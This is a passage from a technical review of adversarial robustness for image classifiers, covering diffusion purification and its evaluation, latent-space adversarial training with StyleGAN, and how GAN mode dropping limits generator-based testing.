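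Pairs from the generator therefore seem to help when added to pixel-space training on a dataset that a small VAE can imitate well. In experiments by Xiao and colleagues on digits and natural images, latent-space training alone gave almost no protection against pixel-space attacks. Jalal and colleagues warn that even when the pairs only supplement pixel-space training, adding too many can lead the classifier to fit the generator's quirks and guess on real digits.

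On CelebA, the share of valid pairs that the classifier labelled differently fell from 57% to 22% after training. The same experiment shows that projection reduces accuracy on unaltered photographs when the generator is less faithful. The ordinary classifier got 97% of these photographs right, but only 84% once the defence had replaced them with the closest faces its GAN could find. Training on the pairs raised this to 90%, so even without an attack, the defended classifier still made more errors than the undefended one.

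### Purification with diffusion models

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, kept the idea of cleaning inputs but dropped the search for a code. Their method, DiffPure, adds random noise to the input and lets a diffusion model remove it. The noisy version of an attacked image $x_a$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ shrinks from 1 towards 0 as more noise goes in. The diffusion model then works backwards from $x_t$ to a clean image, and the classifier labels the result.

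Nie and colleagues prove that the distributions of clean and attacked images never get further apart as noise is added. They look for a noise level high enough to remove the attack but low enough to preserve the picture. For CIFAR10, they chose a level at which $\alpha$ is about 0.9.

The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32 on the diffusion model's pixel scale of −1 to 1, or 0.16 on a scale of 0 to 1. That is about five times 8/255, the most their attacker could change any one number. But a change of 8/255 in all 3,072 numbers has a length of 1.7, while the noise in the direction of that change has a standard deviation of only 0.16. The noise is therefore far too small to hide the attacker's pattern. The defense's success depends largely on whether the diffusion model removes that pattern, which the theorem doesn't address.

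Nie and colleagues first tested DiffPure against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. It correctly classified 70.64% of attacked CIFAR10 images, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4/255, its accuracy was between 41% and 44%, also higher than with adversarial training. When they removed the noise without adding fresh randomness during the process, accuracy under attack on CIFAR10 was only 39.86%. They suspected that a defence with less randomness is easier to attack.

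Randomness can improve a defence or merely degrade the attacker's gradients. Telling which has happened requires computing gradients through dozens of denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory by solving a second differential equation for the gradient, but the result is only as accurate as the numerical solver. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed the attack on a process that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. They used 200 steps of projected gradient descent and averaged each gradient over 20 random runs of the defence.

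Under this attack DiffPure's accuracy was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% under the same attack with the original gradient method. GDMP, a related defence, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06%. AutoAttack left DiffPure at 63.60% even with the better gradients, so both the original gradients and the choice of attack had made it look more robust than it was. At 46.84%, DiffPure no longer had its reported lead over adversarial training.

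*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) later computed exact gradients through the whole purification process and also found that DiffPure and GDMP do worse than first claimed. *ADBM* (2024) judged the earlier tests of DiffPure insufficient and likewise recommended full gradients with many steps and many random runs. *AMRM-Pure* (July 2026) still cautioned that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of these defences, citing studies from 2024 and 2025.

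The newest methods report much higher numbers, but under different attacks from Lee and Kim's. *NADD* (2026) claims a record on ImageNet, measured with AutoAttack. On CIFAR10 it beats Lee and Kim's own defence by nearly three points under BPDA with averaging. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 67.9% on CIFAR10 under 200 steps of BPDA without averaging, and lists DiffPure at 42.2% under a different attack that averages over the randomness. Testing with BPDA had also overstated GDMP's accuracy by 51 points.

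The highest of these figures is 88.56% on CIFAR10, which *TARO* (2026) reached with a larger classifier. Its attack took 20 steps, a tenth as many as Lee and Kim's, and used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. Until someone tests the defense against the longer attack with full gradients, 88.56% is best read as an upper limit on its robustness.

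## Latent training on natural images with StyleGAN

Before Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) published *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, latent-space adversarial training had worked best on letters and digits. When it failed on richer images, nobody could tell whether the method or the generator was at fault. To try to rule out the generator, they built a dataset by replacing every photograph with the closest image their generator could produce. Defense-GAN uses the same projection to clean each input.

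### Photographs redrawn by a generator

They hand-picked photographs from ten broad ImageNet categories, 69,480 for training and 7,200 for testing. They then trained a StyleGAN, a GAN that generates an image in two stages, on the training photographs. One network turns a random code $z$ into a style code $w$, and a second network $g$ generates the image from $w$, starting with the coarse layout and adding finer detail layer by layer.

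For each photograph $x_i$, they then searched for the style code whose image came closest:

$$w_i = \arg\min_w\; \text{LPIPS}(g(w), x_i) + \|g(w) - x_i\|_1$$

The second term adds up the pixel differences. LPIPS compares the activations that the two images produce inside a trained network, and it matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel distances do. On-Manifold ImageNet consists of the redrawn images $g(w_i)$ with the labels of the original photographs.

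In the published version of the paper, Lin and colleagues search a larger space, with a separate style code for each layer, because photographs are easier to fit there. This enlarges the manifold to include many combinations of styles that did not occur during StyleGAN's training, some of which may look unnatural.

Every image in the dataset has an exact code. The manifold is therefore known exactly, as it was for the synthetic letters of Stutz and colleagues, but here only because the data were changed to fit the generator. On the line from the first section, suppose again that the generator for the positive class only uses codes from 0.25 upwards. The classifier $\text{sign}(x_1 - 0.2 + 10x_2)$ misclassifies the real input (0.1, 0), but projection moves that input to (0.25, 0), which the classifier gets right. The test set stays the same size but no longer includes this error.

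On-Manifold ImageNet likewise lacks anything StyleGAN cannot generate, because projection removes it, and GANs sometimes omit whole classes of object. Lin and colleagues also do not report having people check that each projected image still matched its label.

### Training against both attacks

The latent attack looks for the worst small change $\lambda$ to an image's style code:

$$\max_{\|\lambda\|_\infty \le 0.02} L\big(f(g(w_i+\lambda)),\, y_i\big)$$

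Lin and colleagues compared it with a pixel-space attack that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Both attacks took 50 steps in testing. They trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, in several ways, including a combination that they call dual manifold adversarial training (DMAT):

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \Big\{ \max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i)+\delta), y_i\big) + \max_{\lambda} L\big(f_\theta(g(w_i+\lambda)), y_i\big) \Big\}$$

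At every training step, DMAT makes two altered versions of each image, one with pixel noise $\delta$ and one with a changed latent code, and updates the network on both. The table gives percentage accuracy on the projected test images.

| Training | No attack | Pixel-space attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Pixel-space | 73.31 | 38.88 | 7.23 |
| Latent-space, one-step attack | 80.77 | 0.03 | 20.19 |
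| Latent-space, five-step attack | 78.10 | 0.25 | 27.53 |
| DMAT | 77.96 | 37.86 | 20.53 |

Latent-space training gave practically no protection against the pixel-space attack. A weaker test would have hidden this, because the network trained on five-step latent attacks still classified 21.68% of images correctly under a one-step pixel-space attack. Pixel-space training helped only slightly against the latent attack. DMAT kept nearly all of the pixel-space robustness and much of the latent robustness, though the latent attack still fooled it on almost four images in five. On unaltered images, it was more accurate than the normally trained network.

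The ImageNet rows in the comparison by Xiao and colleagues repeat these measurements, so they are not a second test. (Their 0.03% for latent-space training under the pixel-space attack comes from the one-step version, while the rest of that row comes from the five-step version.)

Both versions of latent-space training raised ordinary accuracy, which is consistent with Stutz and colleagues' claim that on-manifold robustness is the same as generalization. But the five-step version was almost three points less accurate than the one-step version, even though it was seven points more robust to the latent attack.

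Xiao and colleagues found the opposite effect with a VAE on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where accuracy fell from 67% to 45%. They acknowledge that their VAE was a poor model of these images and that even a small change to a code blurred the picture. Their networks therefore trained on blurred images and were tested on sharp ones. In the StyleGAN experiment, the training and test images came from the same generator, which avoids this mismatch. The difference between the two results may be due as much to the projected test set as to StyleGAN's better pictures.

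### Unfamiliar attacks and real photographs

Lin and colleagues also tried attacks that none of the networks had trained on. Three of these attacks search for the pattern of fog, snow or JPEG compression artifacts that most reduces a network's accuracy, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary bad weather. The researchers then repeated the tests on the original, unprojected photographs. In each cell below, the first figure is accuracy on projected images and the second is accuracy on the original photographs.

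| Training | No attack | Fog | Snow | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74.72 / 67.21 | 0.03 / 0.38 | 0.06 / 0.35 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Pixel-space | 73.31 / 71.08 | 19.76 / 23.28 | 46.39 / 45.88 | 10.23 / 9.00 |
| Latent-space, one-step | 80.77 / 79.15 | 11.12 / 23.41 | 13.82 / 24.00 | 0.26 / 0.41 |
| Latent-space, five-step | 78.10 / 73.88 | 22.39 / 32.34 | 28.38 / 36.66 | 0.49 / 0.52 |
| DMAT | 77.96 / 74.72 | 31.78 / 36.25 | 51.19 / 50.56 | 14.31 / 13.29 |

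DMAT did best against all three attacks on both sets of images. Its lead over pixel-space training was largest for fog, at 12 points on projected images and 13 on photographs. It also gained about nine points on both sets against an attack limited by Euclidean length. The advantage was less consistent when Lin and colleagues built DMAT on TRADES instead of ordinary adversarial training. Accuracy rose from 18% to 31% under fog and from 14% to 24% under JPEG faults, but it fell by a point under snow.

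The results on photographs matter most, because they show that the gains do not depend on testing with images generated by StyleGAN. The column for the attack limited by the $\ell_1$ norm is doubtful, since its figures for all four adversarially trained networks are identical on photographs and on projected images, probably because of a copying error. The latent attack needs an image with an exact code, so it was not run on the photographs, and how these networks respond to realistic variations of a photograph that StyleGAN cannot generate is still unknown.

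All the networks trained on redrawn images, including the one with normal training, whose accuracy fell from 75% to 67% on photographs. Anyone who has the photographs would train on them directly, but Lin and colleagues do not report how accurate such a network would be. It is therefore unclear whether the 79% that latent-space training reached is an improvement over training on photographs.

The DMAT experiments also did not include random changes to the latent codes. DMAT trains on more varied images than pixel-space training does, so some of its advantage might come from the variety alone rather than from the search for the worst case.

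### Why the two attacks go in different directions

Xiao and colleagues explain the lack of shared protection with their Gaussian model, in which the data have variance $\lambda_i$ along the $i$-th main direction. The loss is high for inputs that are unusual for their class. Suppose an input lies $v_i$ from the centre in direction $i$. The most damaging pixel-space change then moves it further out by

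$$\frac{v_i}{c\,\lambda_i - 1}$$

where $c$ is the attacker's penalty for large changes. If the data lie exactly on a flat manifold, the most damaging latent change, with its own penalty $c'$, moves the input by

$$\frac{v_i}{c' - 1}$$

If one direction has variance 100 and another has variance 1, an input one standard deviation from the centre in each is 10 away in the wide direction and 1 away in the narrow one. With $c = 2$, the pixel-space attack moves this input by 0.05 in the wide direction and 1 in the narrow one. With $c' = 11$, the latent attack moves it by 1 in the wide direction and 0.1 in the narrow one.

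This happens because the two attackers measure their steps in different spaces. In pixel space, steps of the same length count equally in every direction, but they do more damage in a direction where the data cloud is narrow, because even a small move there makes the input unusual. A generator that fits the cloud has to stretch its codes to match the data, so the same step in the code moves the image ten times further in the wide direction than in the narrow one.

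Real networks behaved in much the same way. On MNIST and CIFAR10, Xiao and colleagues found that latent attacks moved images mainly along the directions in which the training data vary most. They also altered whole datasets with attacks on trained networks. Attacks on the network trained in pixel space increased the data's small variances, while latent attacks on the network trained in latent space increased the large ones.

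The theory also fits the results of the attacks that Lin and colleagues tried. Photographs vary a lot in broad patterns of light and dark and much less in fine texture. Five-step latent training alone did slightly better than pixel-space training against fog, which is a broad, smooth change. Against the Gabor attack, which adds fine stripes, it reached only 5% accuracy, compared with 50% for pixel-space training.

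But the loss in this theory measures how unusual an input is for its own class, not whether it has come to resemble the other class. The resulting classifier labels an input $x$ by the sign of $\mu^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$, where the two classes have centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and share the covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The most efficient latent step against this classifier therefore points straight from one class centre to the other. A large step would mostly turn one kind of input into the other, changing its correct label rather than exposing a fault in the classifier.

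In Xiao and colleagues' test without a generator, pixel-space attacks lowered a normally trained CIFAR-10 network's accuracy more along the directions in which the data vary most than along those in which they vary least. They claim the same for adversarially trained networks, but the two accuracies they give, as written, show the opposite. When they trained CIFAR-10 networks on attacks confined to the 100 directions of greatest variation, ordinary accuracy improved but robustness to unrestricted attacks did not. On CIFAR-100, this kind of training left ordinary accuracy unchanged.

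*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) attributes more adversarial examples to directions off the manifold. Its images came from a drawing procedure with usable gradients, so each attack could be split into a part along the manifold and a part away from it. Training with random pixel noise raised accuracy under a small attack from 13% to 93%, so 92% of the previously successful attacks failed. The paper counts these as explained by the off-manifold hypothesis, arguing that noise thickens the manifold until it includes the attacked images. That count may be somewhat high, since training with noise could also correct some errors on the manifold.

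### A generator that can draw every image

Several of the same researchers later tried to do without projection. Lau, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolated Joint Space Adversarial Training for Robust and Generalizable Defenses*, point out that DMAT assumes an exact manifold while real test images lie off it. They replaced StyleGAN with a normalizing flow, a generator $G$ that can run backwards, so that every image $x$ has an exact code $G^{-1}(x)$. Their attack changes the code and the pixels of the same image together:

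$$\max_{\delta,\,\lambda} L\big(f(G(G^{-1}(x)+\lambda)+\delta),\, y\big)$$

They also mix each training image with another before attacking it, and report better robustness on CIFAR10 than with ordinary adversarial training.

A flow solves the coverage problem by giving every image a code, but it no longer confines the search to a manifold. Its codes have as many numbers as its images, and even pure noise has a code, as would (1, −0.11) in the line example. Only the limit on the size of $\lambda$ keeps the search realistic. This can work if the flow has learned the data well, because a small step in the code then moves the image very little in directions where the data hardly vary. But the flow rules out no image outright, so a test that uses it depends on how well the flow measures distance.

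More recent methods often start from an existing autoencoder. Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Adversarial Robustness via Manifold Projection*, place one inside pixel-space adversarial training, where it moves the attacked images closer to normal ones and makes them easier to learn from. Attacks can also use an existing autoencoder. *Latent Transfer Attack* gets an image's code directly from Stable Diffusion's encoder and changes it to fool a substitute classifier, in the hope that the decoded image will also fool other classifiers.

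### Changing only what should not matter

Lin and colleagues try to preserve the label by allowing only small changes to the code. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations*, instead allow large changes, but only to the part of the code that should have no effect on the label. They divide the code into $z_\parallel$, which may determine the label, and $z_\perp$, which should be irrelevant to it:

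$$P(y \mid z_\parallel, z_\perp) = P(y \mid z_\parallel)$$

This condition allows the irrelevant part to be correlated with the label. If most 3s in a dataset are green, colour helps to predict the digit, but it adds nothing once the shape is known. A classifier that relies on colour will fail when the colours change, and the search is meant to expose this:

$$\max_{\tilde z_\perp} L\big(f(\text{dec}(z_\parallel, \tilde z_\perp)),\, y\big)$$

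Here $\text{dec}$ is the part of StyleGAN that generates an image from its style codes. The codes for the coarse layers affect features such as pose, while those for the fine layers mainly affect the colours. In the example code for faces, a picture's style codes form 18 rows of 512 numbers. The first eight rows stay fixed and the search may replace the other ten, so one person's face can take on the colouring and lighting of another picture.

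To find codes for a real photograph, Gowal and colleagues start from StyleGAN's average style code and adjust it over 2,000 gradient steps until the generated image matches the photograph in both its pixels and the activations of a trained network. Several codes can produce the same image, but some don't mix well with other styles. So at each step they also swap in random fine codes and penalise the result if it no longer resembles the photograph.

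During training, the search draws random fine codes for an image and improves them with seven gradient steps, moving no number by more than 0.03. It does this five times and keeps the version with the highest loss. Most of the variation therefore comes from the random draws. Gowal and colleagues call the method AdvMix and compare it with RandMix, which uses a random style without any search. The DMAT experiments lack this kind of control.

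### When the worst case beats random variation

The first dataset was a version of MNIST in which each digit had a typical colour in training but a random colour in testing. Both kinds of mixing beat normal and pixel-space training, however strongly colour was linked to digit. When StyleGAN drew all colours equally often, searching for the worst case made almost no difference.

To see what happens when the generator is biased, Gowal and colleagues trained StyleGAN mostly on red digits. They limited the colours to red, green and blue, and used a simple linear classifier.

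| Share of red digits in StyleGAN's training | RandMix | AdvMix |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced colours | 88.55% | 85.07% |
| 99% | 83.18% | 85.02% |
| 99.9% | 53.56% | 85.00% |

Random mixing almost never produced the rare colours, so the classifier did not learn to ignore them. The worst-case search found them and kept using them as long as they caused errors. A search can make up for a generator that produces some inputs too rarely, but it would have found no green or blue digits if StyleGAN had been unable to generate them.

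On CelebA, Gowal and colleagues used an existing StyleGAN for faces and trained networks to recognize four attributes. They name only one, smiling, and withhold the other three as sensitive. In the table, the first figure is accuracy on ordinary test images and the second is accuracy after a longer search for a misclassified version of each image.

| Training | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
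|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.49 / 40.35 | 90.22 / 18.60 | 83.52 / 3.31 | 78.05 / 0.23 |
| Pixel-space, up to 4/255 | 95.34 / 48.91 | 91.11 / 60.93 | 81.43 / 52.92 | 76.61 / 9.74 |
| Cut-Mix | 97.18 / 32.86 | 90.88 / 15.46 | 85.67 / 1.47 | 78.50 / 0.19 |
| RandMix | 96.70 / 39.41 | 90.36 / 23.51 | 84.49 / 3.19 | 76.41 / 0.42 |
| AdvMix | 97.56 / 84.29 | 92.29 / 74.55 | 85.65 / 69.55 | 79.47 / 47.95 |

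AdvMix improved ordinary accuracy on all four attributes, by between 1.1 and 2.1 points. For smiling, it removed about a fifth of the errors. RandMix gained less on three attributes and lost accuracy on the fourth, so on these faces the search itself helped beyond the effect of extra variety. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the training and test photographs differ slightly in colour and lighting, and that AdvMix prepares the network for this difference.

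The Cut-Mix row is some evidence against the idea that on-manifold robustness and generalization are the same thing. Cut-Mix, which pastes part of one image into another, raised ordinary accuracy and lowered accuracy under the search for every attribute. Some of the differences are small.

Pixel-space training also protected these networks against latent attacks much better than it had protected those of Lin and colleagues, at least on smiling and attribute 3. This may be because the latent search here mostly alters colour, which a pixel-space attack can also alter slightly, as Gowal and colleagues note for coloured digits. They also shrank the faces to 64 by 64 pixels before classifying them, which removes much of the other fine detail that StyleGAN's last layers add.

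### What the split has to get right

All of this depends on the fine codes never changing the label, which Gowal and colleagues assume but do not test with human judges. The assumption is plausible for smiling, since a smile is mostly defined by shape. The normally trained network was more likely to classify a face as smiling when the search gave it brighter skin and rosier cheeks. Gowal and colleagues think the network had learned to associate smiles with flash photography. That would be a fault, because a flash does not determine whether someone is smiling.

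The same split would be wrong for other CelebA attributes, such as blond hair or lipstick, because the fine codes control colour. Three of the four attributes are not named, so readers can't check whether the split suits them. The normally trained network's 0.23% on attribute 4 could mean that it relied almost entirely on colour and lighting, or that the search often changed the attribute itself.

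The training results are some indirect evidence that the search did not often change the true label. If it had, AdvMix would have trained the network on wrong labels, and accuracy on real photographs should have fallen. Instead it rose, even on attribute 4. Accuracy could still have risen with a modest number of wrong labels, however. Gowal and colleagues also acknowledge that a suitable split is rarely available, because people do not always know which variations should leave the label unchanged.

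## What an image generator leaves out

In the colour experiment by Gowal and colleagues, StyleGAN rarely produced green or blue digits, but it produced enough for the worst-case search to make up for their rarity. If a generator never produces some kind of input, searching its codes can't find the classifier's errors on that kind of input, and the results don't show that anything is missing. This failure to produce part of the data is called mode dropping, and GANs are especially prone to it. A mode is a region where the data are concentrated, such as the images of one digit.

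### Why GANs drop modes

The generator's loss is an average over generated images only. Sharma and Namboodiri (2018) point out in *No Modes left behind* that it therefore contains no penalty for losing a mode. In the line example, if the generator uses only codes from 0.25 upwards, its loss never includes the real points between 0 and 0.25.

The discriminator does train on those real points, so it could in principle draw the generator towards them. Che, Li and colleagues (2016) explain in *Mode Regularized Generative Adversarial Networks* why this pull is weak. Generated images nearly always differ slightly from real ones, so the discriminator learns to output almost 1 on all real data and almost 0 on all generated data. Its output is then no higher at a missing mode than at one the generator already imitates. The generator also learns only from the images it produces, so a small mode has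 no influence on it unless some of those images already fall near it.

Another explanation concerns the kind of mismatch that GAN training penalises. Let $p$ be the density of the real data and $g$ that of the generated data. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, depends on their order:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,g) = \int p \log\frac{p}{g}, \qquad \text{KL}(g\,\|\,p) = \int g \log\frac{g}{p}$$

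In *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs*, Li and Malik (2018) cite a proof by Arjovsky and Bottou that the most common form of GAN training, given an ideal discriminator, minimises the reverse KL divergence, $\text{KL}(g\,\|\,p)$, minus a bounded quantity. If a generator omits 1% of the data and copies the rest perfectly, its reverse divergence is $\log(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01. Its forward divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,g)$, is infinite because $g$ is zero on the missing 1%. If the generator instead covers all the data but 1% of its images are nonsense, the two values swap. The reverse divergence therefore penalises omissions very little and unrealistic images heavily.

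Li and Malik caution that the proof assumes access to the true data distribution. With a finite training set, the reverse divergence is infinite or undefined for any generator that can produce new images, so a real GAN can't literally be minimising it. The proof is therefore better evidence of how training tends to push a GAN than of the result it reaches.

A discriminator of limited size can also miss what the generator leaves out. Li and Malik cite a result by Arora and colleagues that a discriminator cannot in general detect mode dropping if its number of parameters grows only polynomially with the dimension of the data. The generator can then finish training with exponentially many modes missing. Roughly, a small network can compare only a limited number of features of two collections of images, and a generator can match those features with far fewer kinds of image than the data contain.

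### What likelihood training costs

Maximum likelihood training maximises the product of the model's densities at the training examples, which amounts to minimising $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,g)$. A density near zero at one example makes the whole product tiny, so Li and Malik conclude that these models effectively cannot drop modes. But a model too simple for its data then has to assign probability to places where there are no data.

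An example in *Rethinking Generative Mode Coverage* (Zhong, Mo and colleagues, 2019) lets us compare the two faults. 90% of the data follow a bell curve centered on 0, and 5% each follow bell curves centered on −10 and 10, all with standard deviation 1. The model is a single bell curve. If it copies the central one, its reverse KL divergence is at most 0.16, but it produces points from the two side modes only about once in a billion draws.

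The divergence in the other direction is about 4.6, so maximum likelihood would instead give a curve with a standard deviation of about 3.3. That curve reaches the side modes but places a third of its samples between 3 and 7 from the centre, where only 0.3% of the data lie. In images, this often shows up as blur. It is the less dangerous fault for a tester, since people can discard unrealistic images.

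Likelihood-based training doesn't always prevent omissions. Zhong and colleagues built a two-dimensional dataset with a large mode and a small one, with 400 points in the large mode for every point in the small one. A VAE, a GAN and a model fitted with expectation-maximization, a classical likelihood method, all missed the small mode. The penalty for missing a mode is smaller when the mode holds less of the data, and a VAE maximises only a lower bound on the likelihood.

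### People and fences that disappear

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for omissions in GANs that generate bedrooms and churches. They used a segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image with one of 336 classes, such as bed, curtain or person. They ran it on 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images and measured how much area each class took up. To summarise the difference in one number, they calculated

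$$\|\mu_g - \mu_t\|^2 + \text{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $\mu_g$ and $\mu_t$ are the average areas in the generated and the real images, and $\Sigma_g$ and $\Sigma_t$ describe how the areas vary together.

| Bedroom images compared with real ones | Distance |
|---|---|
| WGAN-GP | 428.4 |
| Progressive GAN | 85.2 |
| StyleGAN | 22.6 |
| Another sample of real photographs | 5.57 |

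StyleGAN came closest to the real photographs, but it was still four times as far from them as two samples of real photographs were from each other, and it generated too few doors, wardrobes and people. WGAN-GP did not even generate enough beds. In its images of churches, Progressive GAN left out people, cars and fences. Bau and colleagues note that the GAN left out people although they are more common in the photographs than other classes, such as fountains, so rarity can't be the whole explanation.

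A low count could also mean that the generator drew people so badly that the segmentation network failed to recognise them. To see what happened in individual images, Bau and colleagues took photographs that contained the missing objects and looked for the closest image the generator could produce. Defense-GAN uses the same kind of search, but the search fails on large generators. With a 15-layer Progressive GAN, gradient descent on the code could not accurately rebuild even images that the GAN itself had generated. A poor reconstruction of a photograph would therefore not prove that the generator was unable to produce it.

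They solved this by inverting only the later layers. They split the generator into

$$G(z) = G_f\big(g_n(\cdots g_1(z))\big)$$

where the early layers $g_1, \dots, g_n$ turn the code into an intermediate array $r$, and the later layers $G_f$ turn $r$ into an image. Every image that $G$ can produce is $G_f(r)$ for some $r$, so the range of $G$ lies inside the range of $G_f$. If no array $r$ leads to a given image, no code $z$ can lead to it either, and an omission in the later layers holds for the whole generator. A successful reconstruction proves less, because it may use an array that the early layers never produce.

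To find $r$, they first trained another network to estimate the photograph's code. They then made small changes to the output of each early layer until the final image matched the photograph as closely as possible. This method was more than 99% accurate on generated images, so they attribute large differences on real photographs to the generator.

In those reconstructions, large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence disappeared completely. The generator filled the space as if they had never been there, rather than drawing them badly. This is expected from the GAN loss, because a discriminator can easily detect a misshapen person, but an empty churchyard looks real.

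The generator might still draw a person for very unusual codes. The reconstructions don't rule this out, because Bau and colleagues measured the method's accuracy on 100 generated images and kept $r$ close to arrays that the early layers produce. Such codes would hardly affect random samples but could matter to a worst-case search.

Reconstruction can also change what an image shows. Given a photograph of a dining room, the bedroom GAN turned a table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. A defence that projects its inputs onto such a generator's range could therefore change their true labels.

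### How a 1% omission hides a 40% error rate

Suppose a classifier gets 40% of a certain group of inputs wrong and 0.5% of all others, and the group makes up 1% of the data. Its average error is

$$0.01 \times 0.40 + 0.99 \times 0.005 = 0.00895$$

or about 0.9%. Now test the classifier on a generator that drops the group but reproduces everything else in the right proportions.

| | Real data | Generated data |
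|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| Error in the worst group | 40% | 0.5% |

The average error changes by only 0.4 percentage points, but the worst-group error falls from 40% to 0.5%. The generator nevertheless looks almost perfect by the total variation distance, a common way to compare two distributions:

$$\frac12 \int |p(x) - g(x)|\,dx$$

The missing group contributes 0.01 to the integral. The generator spreads that 1% of probability over all other inputs, which contributes another 0.01, so the distance, which is half the integral, is just 1%.

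If the labels are correct, any classifier's average errors on real and generated data differ by at most this total variation distance. But if a group's share of the data is smaller than the distance, the generator may have dropped the group entirely, so the distance places no useful limit on the error within that group. Latent-space adversarial training cannot correct errors in a missing group, because it only works on errors that the generator can produce.

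Anyone who knew about the group could easily spot its absence, because 10,000 real images would contain about 100 of its members and 10,000 generated images would contain none. Bau and colleagues could make this comparison for people and fences because their segmentation network had a class for each, but a missing group is much harder to notice when nobody has thought to count it.

### Asking for coverage at every point

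Zhong and colleagues propose a stricter requirement, pointwise coverage:

$$g(x) \ge \psi\, p(x) \quad \text{for every } x$$

Here $\psi$ is a constant between 0 and 1. With $\psi = 0.1$, the generator must produce every kind of input at least a tenth as often as it occurs in the data. The total variation distance is then at most $1-\psi$, but a small distance doesn't guarantee any pointwise coverage. In the example above, the distance is 1% and $\psi$ is zero.

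Even a small $\psi$ helps a search. The group's misclassified members make up 0.4% of the real data, so with $\psi = 1/30$ they would make up at least 0.013% of the generated data. Ten thousand random draws would then have about a 74% chance of including at least one of them, and a search that follows the classifier's loss should do better.

To achieve pointwise coverage, Zhong and colleagues train several generators in turn. All training examples start with the same weight. After each round, a discriminator estimates how likely the new generator is to produce each example. If that probability is below $\delta$ times the example's share of the original data, the example's weight doubles before the next generator trains. A group that the generators repeatedly fail to produce therefore gains weight until it makes up enough of the training data for a later generator to learn it. The final model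 picks one of the generators at random for each image.

If each generator is within a total variation distance $\gamma$ of its own reweighted data, they prove that the mixture achieves

$$\psi = \left(1 - \frac{\gamma + 2\delta}{\ln 2} - \eta\right)\delta$$

where $\eta$ is an allowance that shrinks as the number of generators grows. For $\gamma = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, they recommend a $\delta$ of about 1/4 and report a $\psi$ of at least 1/30. (The formula actually gives about 1/32 there, and about 1/16 if $\delta$ is 0.15.) Such a small $\eta$ is expensive, since the theorem would need about 1,600 generators to cover every single image in a set of 60,000.

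The experiment used a mixture of 30 generators, trained on the 60,000 pictures of clothing in Fashion-MNIST plus 100 handwritten 1s from MNIST. The 1s made up about 0.17% of the data. A classifier labelled 289 of 900,000 images from the mixture as 1s, or 0.03%, about a fifth of their share in the training data. A single GAN of similar total size produced 13 images labelled as 1s, and AdaGAN, an earlier method with several generators, produced 60, but none of those images looked like a 1. However, a single GAN learned to draw some 1s when the data contained 300 of them.

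The proof depends on the assumption about $\gamma$, which Zhong and colleagues expect most existing generative models to meet. This seems doubtful for photographs, because Che and colleagues observe that real and generated images lie on separate manifolds in almost all practical situations. The total variation distance between their distributions is then 1, its maximum, and no generator covers any real photograph exactly. Pointwise coverage is therefore useful for photographs only if sufficiently similar images count as the same, which requires deciding how similar they must be.

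### Measuring coverage

Nobody knows $p$ or $g$ for photographs, so researchers measure coverage indirectly. As *Enhanced Low-Density Region Exploration in Classifier-Guided Diffusion Models* (2026) describes, the most common scores compare real and generated images in a feature space, the activations of a trained network. To calculate recall, researchers draw a ball around each generated image, reaching its $k$-th nearest generated neighbour, and count the share of real images inside at least one ball. For a related score, itself called coverage, they draw the balls around real images and count how many contain a generated one.

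The Vendi score needs no real images for comparison. It starts from a table of similarities between $n$ images, divides the table by $n$, and uses its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

The result is 1 if all images are identical and $n$ if no two are at all alike, so one can read it as an effective number of different images. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, give all three scores for several ImageNet generators, including these:

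| Images | Recall | Coverage | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN | 0.44 | 0.57 | 1,655 |
| StyleGAN-XL | 0.74 | 0.96 | 2,210 |
| LDM (diffusion) | 0.76 | 0.93 | 2,155 |
| ADM (diffusion) | 0.79 | 0.89 | 2,280 |
| Real photographs | – | – | 2,534 |

BigGAN is the least varied on all three scores, but the ranking of the other three models depends on the score. Among them, StyleGAN-XL has the highest coverage and the lowest recall. An isolated generated image can also inflate recall, because its ball is large and may include real images that look quite different. All three scores miss any difference that the feature network doesn't capture. Their most serious fault for a worst-case search is that they are averages, so losing a group that makes up 1% of the data lowers recall or coverage by at most about 0.01.

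A generator can also raise its Vendi score by producing varied nonsense. The score grows with the number of images, so comparisons need samples of equal size. On ImageNet, it was still rising at 20,000 real images, about the largest sample for which an exact calculation is practical.

Che and colleagues instead train a new discriminator after the generator is finished and run it on real test images. Ideally it estimates

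$$\frac{p(x)}{p(x) + g(x)}$$

which is close to 1 for a real image that the generator never produces. This singles out individual images, unlike an average score. But the discriminator might recognise real images just from fine detail that the generator never gets right, in which case every image looks like an omission. Che and colleagues add random noise to the images to make this harder.

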